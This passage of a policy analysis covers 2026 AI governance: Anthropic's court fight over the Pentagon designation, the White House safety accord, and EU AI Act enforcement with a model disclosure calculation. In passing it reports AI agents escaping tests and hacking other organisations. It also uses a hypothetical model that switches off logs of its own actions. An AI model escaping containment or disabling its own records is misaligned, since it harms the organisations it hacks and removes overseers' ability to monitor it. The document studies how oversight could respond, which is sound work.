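Anthropic used a court to impose sanctions on the government, which Putnam doubted weaker parties could often do to stronger ones. Lin's injunction stopped the measures that affected the most customers, and the lawsuit forced the government to produce its reasons, which Anthropic had not seen before it sued. Having to defend those reasons led the government to stop claiming that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, and to concede that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company.

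The Pentagon's internal procedure did much less for Anthropic. It gave the company 30 days to appeal, but the appeal went to the department that had imposed the penalty. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon upheld its decision in June and that Anthropic complained it had not been told promptly. Forst's account would lead us to expect this difference, since a hearing helps a weaker party trust a stronger one only if the stronger one might lose.

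But the courts acted slowly and on only part of the problem. The Pentagon's order gave its staff 180 days from 5 March to remove Claude, and that deadline passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the Washington ruling. Neither court could have restored the relationship, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

The remaining harm to Anthropic is hard to measure. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But the appeals judges noted that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and it went public in November at almost $2 trillion. Lin answered that growth under her injunction is little evidence of what the full measures would have done. That seems right, and it makes the injunction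 look more important than her final ruling. A small company might have lost its customers before any judge ruled.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad legal importance. News reports up to early December mention no decision, so the designation under the 2018 law stands.

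The ruling has not changed the Pentagon's opinion of Anthropic either. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, Michael appeared on CNBC. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid the use of its software for managing battlefields or developing weapons. According to Lin's order, only the restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were still in dispute by the end of the negotiations.

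Congress could settle the question more simply than the courts can. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing in Lin's court, reports that the next defence appropriation bill then included a ban on designating American companies for declining contract terms. If the ban became law, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could still lose the contract, but the government could no longer use that refusal to drive away the company's other customers.

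## The White House accord of September 2026: promises made to a president

On 29 September 2026, four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had lunch at the White House with President Trump and more than a dozen other technology leaders. By the end of the day, Amodei and five of the other leaders had signed a page of safety promises with the president. The companies were under pressure to promise something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

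### What the companies signed

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives the document's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while some outlets used only the part after the colon. The accord is about the models companies are building now, because "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

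Six executives signed with Trump: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Later White House statements name Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch but did not sign. Neither did the leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir.

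The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

1. run controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
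3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies will take the steps whether or not anyone requires them to.

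When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." He also called it almost a constitution. Calling it morally binding adds nothing legally, but a public promise does give other people grounds for complaint if a company breaks it. It matters who received the promise, because the recipient can usually waive it. If the companies made theirs to Trump, he could release them. The text instead refers to building trust with customers and the public, who cannot check whether the companies keep their word.

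The idea came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. The two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Huang gathered support. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, reports that Politico's sources also called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

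A company that writes its own obligations is unlikely to choose ones it would struggle to meet. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before.

### The promises of 2023

Joe Biden's White House obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in July 2023. More companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

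It is hard to say how well the companies kept these promises, because nobody had the job of checking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on the public record. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had had less time than the others. A low score may mean that a company broke its promises or only that it did not publicise its work. The promises were also often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them.

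The study recommends that future commitments fit particular companies and allow the public to verify them. The 2026 accord does neither, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same four promises as OpenAI, and no company has to publish an audit. The accord does improve on the 2023 commitments in one way, because three of its four promises are about checking that companies keep the first. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) also credits the companies with agreeing to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but the published text calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator.

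Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden White House knew voluntary promises would not be enough. Biden therefore followed them later that year with an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, but the order lasted only until he left office.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. It has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Scott Kupor is the government's personnel director and, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen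 Horowitz. Emil Michael is the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a "hostile party" in March, and Anthropic now has to discuss its safety promises with him.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so its report is due in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects, which include standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The force's charter reportedly also includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force used its first meeting, in October, to tell laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

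The warning had little enforcement power behind it. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with banks and brokers. That is a reasonable way to learn from an industry, but those agencies can also examine and punish firms.

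The force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published a statement with dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes much of the statement.

| Date | What each company said it would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" |
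| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for putting technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord only slightly easier to test. A company could meet every December deadline with a list of staff, a signed contract and a press release. The January standards are the company's own, and the board meeting is only an aim. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

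### Who the auditors answer to

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common method of testing. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the published terms do not require anyone to send the report to the government or the public.

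Boeing certifies its own 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as ready to fly, although Sanger says it cannot when he contrasts it with AI companies. The Boeing employees who do this act for the FAA, which can take the power back, whereas the accord's auditors act for the AI company. These auditors are more like the accountants whom listed companies choose and pay to check their accounts, except that financial auditors work to legal standards and investors can read their opinions. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that California took a step in that direction this autumn with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

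There is no penalty for missing a date, though a company that did so might annoy the White House or embarrass itself with investors. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor could also draw the attention of the FTC, which acts against deceptive business practices, but the agency has not announced that it will police the accord.

The arrangement could still help with the logging fault in the opening example. An auditor who works with a company for months has a better chance of finding it than testers who visit for five days, and the internal team would have a duty to get it fixed. The head of safety could also take the problem to the board committee if other managers ignored her. That route matters because the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside staff warnings months before the company's models hacked other systems.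 In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

The accord does much less to get the fault reported to officials. It adds no inspection or fine to the disclosure calculation, so the company still reports the fault only if it puts the chance of unfair treatment below 0.2. An audit might make the company more careful about what it writes down, because people who later sued it could seek the audit report as evidence of what it knew.

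### Evidence of patronage

Trump has favours to give, and the companies have given him a good deal of support. But calling this patronage would require evidence that the favours were informal and that he gave them in return for the support.

Technology leaders gave millions of dollars to Trump's inaugural committee, and several thanked him warmly at a White House dinner in September 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a past critic of Trump, praised him there for being friendly to business and innovation. Microsoft offered students free use of its AI assistant in support of an education initiative led by the first lady, and Google presented a plan to spend $1 billion on education. InfoCom (2025), a Greek technology publication, cites international media reports that the companies wanted lighter regulation, larger subsidies and exemption from tariffs, and notes that several faced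 government antitrust suits. It also describes opposing Trump as risky, since he had attacked individual companies and threatened Apple with tariffs.

Three months later, in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered excessive, and tied some federal broadband money to states' conduct. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* calls this a significant win for several major developers. But the order was public and benefited every developer, including Anthropic, which had supported a California safety law. This makes it ordinary industrial policy, regardless of what the companies had hoped to get for their donations.

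Access to the president looks more like patronage. Trump had planned to sign the draft order with the 90-day review of new models on 21 May 2026. Tech Times, citing Semafor, reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, each phoned him the night before or that morning. Trump cancelled the ceremony and signed the 30-day version in June. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* adds that Sacks's call surprised White House staff who thought he supported the order.

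Those calls changed national policy overnight, and nobody outside the president's circle could have made them. But no source identifies anything the callers gave Trump in return. They argued that the longer review would slow American companies in competition with China, which Trump had long believed about regulation in general. The shorter review benefited OpenAI, which had supported the 90-day version, as well as Meta.

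The evidence on contracts is weaker. *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a 2025 Croatian article from tportal that draws on Gizmodo, reports that firms linked to the investor Peter Thiel, a longtime associate of Sacks, had won several government contracts. One of them, Palantir, did not sign the accord. The article also says that Sacks's investment firm had put $22 million into a start-up that makes tools for government contractors. The investment is a fair reason to ask about his conflicts of interest, but it does not show that any AI company exchanged loyalty for a contract.

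An informal relationship with the government could be most useful to a company when it needs export permission. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics before the Commerce Department restricted its models on 12 June. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, wrote the next day that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". A company that can lose its product in an afternoon, and has to learn from a former official's posts how to get it back, has good reason to look for a protector. Patronage would therefore be tempting, but this doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else accepted it.

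### The case that it was ordinary bargaining

If the accord was meant to protect its signatories, it worked badly. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post very critical of the signatories, reports that the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies the day after the signing. The government also kept defending Anthropic's designation in court. Patrons don't protect their clients from everything, but OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have gained very little.

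Anthropic's signature is also hard to explain as loyalty. Amodei signed the same page as the other signatories, then told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. He called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign, and there is no public sign that the administration has punished either company.

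Zuckerberg's part in the accord recalls Simeon Newman's point that clients often start the exchange by offering support. Trump wanted to avoid new regulation, and he received a ready-made alternative to it, a ceremony, and a document that used his new word for AI. Sacks credited Trump's leadership and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". But industries often offer to regulate themselves when they expect a stricter law, and the AI industry made much the same offer to Biden. The accord's terms are also written down and identical for all six companies, so the next president can read them, unlike the terms of most favours.

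The accord itself is therefore probably not patronage. The phone calls in May come closer, because a few people with personal access obtained a change without others who had an interest in the order getting a chance to respond. Evidence of an exchange would be stronger if the six signatories began receiving permissions or contracts that comparable companies could not get, or if a signatory lost them after criticising the president.

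### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks worries about influence in the other direction, that companies will use the government against their competitors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had backed California's law only because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports.

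Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026 and compared a proposed body for testing and approving models to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted delays, a Chinese victory and "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In September Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together under outside evaluation. Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argues that companies already face large damages claims if their products enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers avoid unpredictable models.

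The economic part of his case is sound but incomplete. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that supports him, notes that an audit costs a large company and a start-up about the same, while liability grows with the harm a product can do. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earned $10 million and 0.02 per cent of one that earned $10 billion. But a law can exempt small developers, as Clark proposed, so that only companies that can afford the extra cost pay it. Damages also come after the harm, and they are a poor remedy if a victim can't prove what the company knew.

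The same piece raises the question of who hired the evaluator, which is worth asking about the accord too. Sacks had said that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. Under the accord, a company may choose any evaluator it considers independent, without anyone outside having to agree. Sacks can welcome the accord without contradicting himself, since a voluntary audit can't keep a competitor off the market, but the accord does nothing to solve the independence problem he identified.

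AI Central argues that the accord itself serves regulatory capture. The six companies have described a system they mostly operate already, and if Congress turns it into law, smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights will have to build it from nothing. That could happen, but it would be odd for Zuckerberg to have designed the accord for that purpose, because the opinion piece in Townhall names Meta, with its open models, as the competitor that compulsory audits would hurt most.

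### The case for duties in law

Defenders of the accord argue that a light arrangement suits a technology that changes this quickly. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump made a related point, saying it was very hard for outsiders "to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The companies' information advantage is a good reason to involve their engineers in the checking, but it also makes it harder to know whether the companies are policing themselves.

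David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". He said serious problems may come soon because new models now arrive within weeks of each other. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of the companies' race. Neither objection depends on the companies being dishonest. A company that sincerely plans a three-month audit may drop it when a competitor releases a better model, and a legal duty would hold the competitor back too.

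A law could also reduce the antitrust risk that the accord creates. The signatories promised to meet and set standards, and competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If Congress set the standards, the companies would have less need to agree on them among themselves.

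Giving officials more power has its own dangers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in June that an opaque review would let an administration block or handicap a model for political reasons while citing security. Engadget published his comments in *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, ten days before the government restricted Anthropic's models. Sacks fears the same from the Democrats. After they won Congress in November, he predicted that they would require federal approval for frontier models and use it to censor them. Both fears are reasons to state the grounds on which officials may stop a release and to let the company appeal. A bipartisan bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court.

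Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and he can veto what Congress passes. A narrower bill might have a better chance, because the FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. The six companies have publicly accepted those principles. Congress would mainly have to decide who approves the auditors, which officials read their reports and what a company pays for missing a deadline.

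## The EU Code of Practice: cooperation with fines in reserve

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks those models create. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they have met these duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies. For a year it could only ask them to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test models, and the Commission has been able to impose fines.

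### What signing gives a company

The Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

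These duties bind companies whether or not they sign the code. The law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the code is meant to add no obligations to those in the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the few companies with the most advanced models need the third. A signature mainly changes how the AI Office deals with a company:

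| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | It follows the code | It finds other adequate means and justifies them |
| What the AI Office checks | Mainly whether it keeps to the code | Whether it meets the Act, with more requests for more detailed information |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | The AI Office treats gaps as good-faith failures and helps to fix them | No such promise |
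| From 2 August 2026 | Fines are possible, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account | Fines are possible |

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories "increased trust", which in practice means they are asked fewer questions. The Commission made this promise before it had seen how any signatory behaved, and signing takes little effort. The promise therefore resembles therapeutic trust, which is given in the hope of encouraging trustworthy behaviour, as when parents lend a teenager the car. Managers of Australian nursing homes did improve when they felt trusted, but their inspectors could also check the homes in person.

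### What the safety chapter requires

A company that signs the safety and security chapter has to do roughly the following:

1. Write a framework that explains how it will identify and measure severe risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible, and give the AI Office a copy.
2. Assess each new model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
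3. Bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed or that it could not find anyone qualified.
4. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.
5. Watch the model after release, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

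This is management-based regulation. The company sets its own limits and can release a model without the AI Office's approval, but it must explain its decision in writing to the AI Office, which can later check it.

That would change the position of the head of safety with the logging fault. The fault belongs in the report because a model that switches off the record of its own actions raises an obvious concern about loss of control. Under the agreement in the opening example, she could stay silent without breaking a promise, but a signatory that left the fault out would breach the code, and quite possibly the Act.

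### How thirteen experts wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. These included model providers, small companies, academics, safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. The experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired working groups and published three drafts. They had expected to finish in May 2025 but published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

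In April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access. They objected that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings.

The Act itself lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may support the process. This makes practical sense because the companies know which tests are feasible. But von Knebel's warning about capture through information applies here too. A chair who spends more time with companies than with their critics may come to think a demand is unworkable because the companies say so.

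The finished code does not settle the argument. Meta thought it too strict to sign, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. But each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the freedom developers most want to keep.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including these seven and Anthropic. DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers are not on it.

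Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's position is that the code adds nothing to the Act, but Meta has a point on some details. For example, the Act's article on the most powerful models does not mention outside evaluators. Meta's chief executive later helped design the White House accord, which promises an outside evaluator, so the company probably objected less to outside checks than to checks that a regulator could enforce.

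xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Google signed everything while warning that the regulation could stifle innovation, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

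### The year of good faith

The Commission said that during the first year, a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment would not be in breach of the code. The AI Office would assume the signatory was acting in good faith and help it comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls supervision in this period "very cooperative". The AI Office gave up little by making this promise, since it could not have punished anyone that year.

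Publishing a summary of training data is one of the simplest duties in the Act, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Yet Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face published detailed ones. Some companies were not yet late, because the deadline for models already on the market in August 2025 is August 2027. But regulators' patience does not seem to have produced much openness about training data.

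Access to models was also slow. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October 2026 AFP article in The New Indian Express, reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, following American export control orders. Anthropic had signed the code and, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The delay is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic trusted the Europeans. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could recur, and European fines would not remove it, since a company may fear Washington more.

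### What the AI Office can do now

Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in turn:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about a model, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require changes, and in the most extreme case make the company withdraw the model.

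The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before each step. If the company offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Putting dialogue before penalties follows the logic of responsive regulation.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act, as passed in 2024, sets the same ceiling for companies that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives it as 1 per cent. The higher figure makes more sense, because a lower fine for refusing would tempt a company to withhold information that revealed a breach.

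The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets rules for evaluations that go well beyond what the British AI Security Institute gets by agreement. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, and every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. British officials gave up asking for weights in 2023 and have to trust companies' word about the logs.

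Companies have some protection in return. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any provider in the past 12 months, and the company can object to the choice. A company facing a fine can see the evidence in the file and gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. It can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections before the Pentagon designated it. In an emergency, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

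The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, did not delay these powers. It postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses of AI in sensitive areas, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms.

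### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request.

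Mondaq describes two sets of questions from the AI Office. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the office. The office thus kept its formal copyright questions for companies that had not talked to it, much as responsive regulation recommends. This may teach companies that cooperation is rewarded. It may also teach them to attend meetings to avoid written questions, because misleading written answers carry fines and misleading statements in informal talks do not.

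The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's refusal to sign has had any consequences for it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed but still faced scrutiny. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Both briefed the Commission, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the briefing came after the post, in which case OpenAI told the public before it told the regulator it had promised to keep informed.

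Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

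A case may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt the Act reaches that far.

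The dispute affects the head of safety too. If her company has signed the code, the logging fault belongs in the report it sends the AI Office before releasing the model. But if the fault lets the model do damage during testing, the company may have no obligation to the AI Office, although the danger is the same.

### When a fine discourages candour

A heavy fine for concealment should make a company readier to report a fault. But the fault may itself be a breach, and then reporting it can lead to a fine as well. The disclosure calculation needs one more term to show this. Let r be the chance that a report results in a fine F for the fault itself. The company now reports when

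q < (b + (d − r)F)/(b + L),

where q is still the chance of unfair treatment and d the chance that officials find a concealed fault. With b = 2, L = 8 and a well-hidden fault, so that d is 0.05, the thresholds are:

| Size of fine | Reported faults never fined (r = 0) | One reported fault in ten fined (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| F = 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| F = 40 | 0.4 | 0 |

A larger fine encourages disclosure if officials never fine reported faults, but discourages it if they are more likely to fine a reported fault than to discover a hidden one. The second case includes the bottom right cell, where the company reports nothing even to officials it trusts completely. Large fines therefore help only if the AI Office is much more lenient with companies that come forward.

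Under the Act, the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of a fine, and must take into account a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount of one. But nothing guarantees leniency, whereas an American rule spares pilots a penalty if they report their own mistakes to NASA. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, other companies will look at how it treated the company's disclosures. These two cases are an imperfect guide, because the hacked organisations could have gone public themselves, so d, the chance of being found out, was much higher than for a fault that only the company knows about.

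The rules on evidence are another reason for caution. A company that volunteers documents agrees that, if they become part of the file in an investigation of another company, that company's outside lawyers and experts may read them. These advisers must not be employees of the company they represent or pass the documents on, but a developer with valuable secrets may still prefer to wait until the Commission demands the documents.

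Evidence from older regulation only partly supports the EU's design. In Australian nursing homes, managers' fear of detection mattered somewhat more than the size of penalties. In New South Wales mines, prosecutions made managers guarded, but years without prosecutions had not improved safety. Both findings suggest that the AI Office should put more effort into finding faults than into threatening fines. Some of its new tools help it find faults. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, adds that the Commission can interview companies' staff during investigations. A company that thinks one of its engineers might disclose a fault has a stronger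 reason to report it first.

### Forty specialists

Using these powers takes staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament before August that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor companies. But AFP put the total at about 125 in October, so the figures may count different groups.

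The office is small by any of these counts. It has to read the replies of more than 30 companies, judge reports on new models, follow up complaints and prepare what may be its first proceedings. If the safety unit still has about 40 people, it has little more than one for each company that received a request. The American aviation regulator had about 45 people overseeing Boeing alone, and they missed the danger in the 737 MAX's flight software. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

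Because its staff is small, the AI Office depends more on what companies tell it. It can demand a model's weights, but it needs specialists to analyze them. It will probably rely on outside experts for much of this work, and Christoph notes that few people outside the companies are qualified to do it.

### Too soft or too heavy

Critics who think the system is too deferential point to the gap for testing, the staff shortage and the EU's decision to shelve new liability rules that would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it is unclear who is responsible when a model that a company has already sold hacks a website. The public also sees little of what the companies disclose. Regnier said the rules had already forced providers to give regulators information, but declined to give details.

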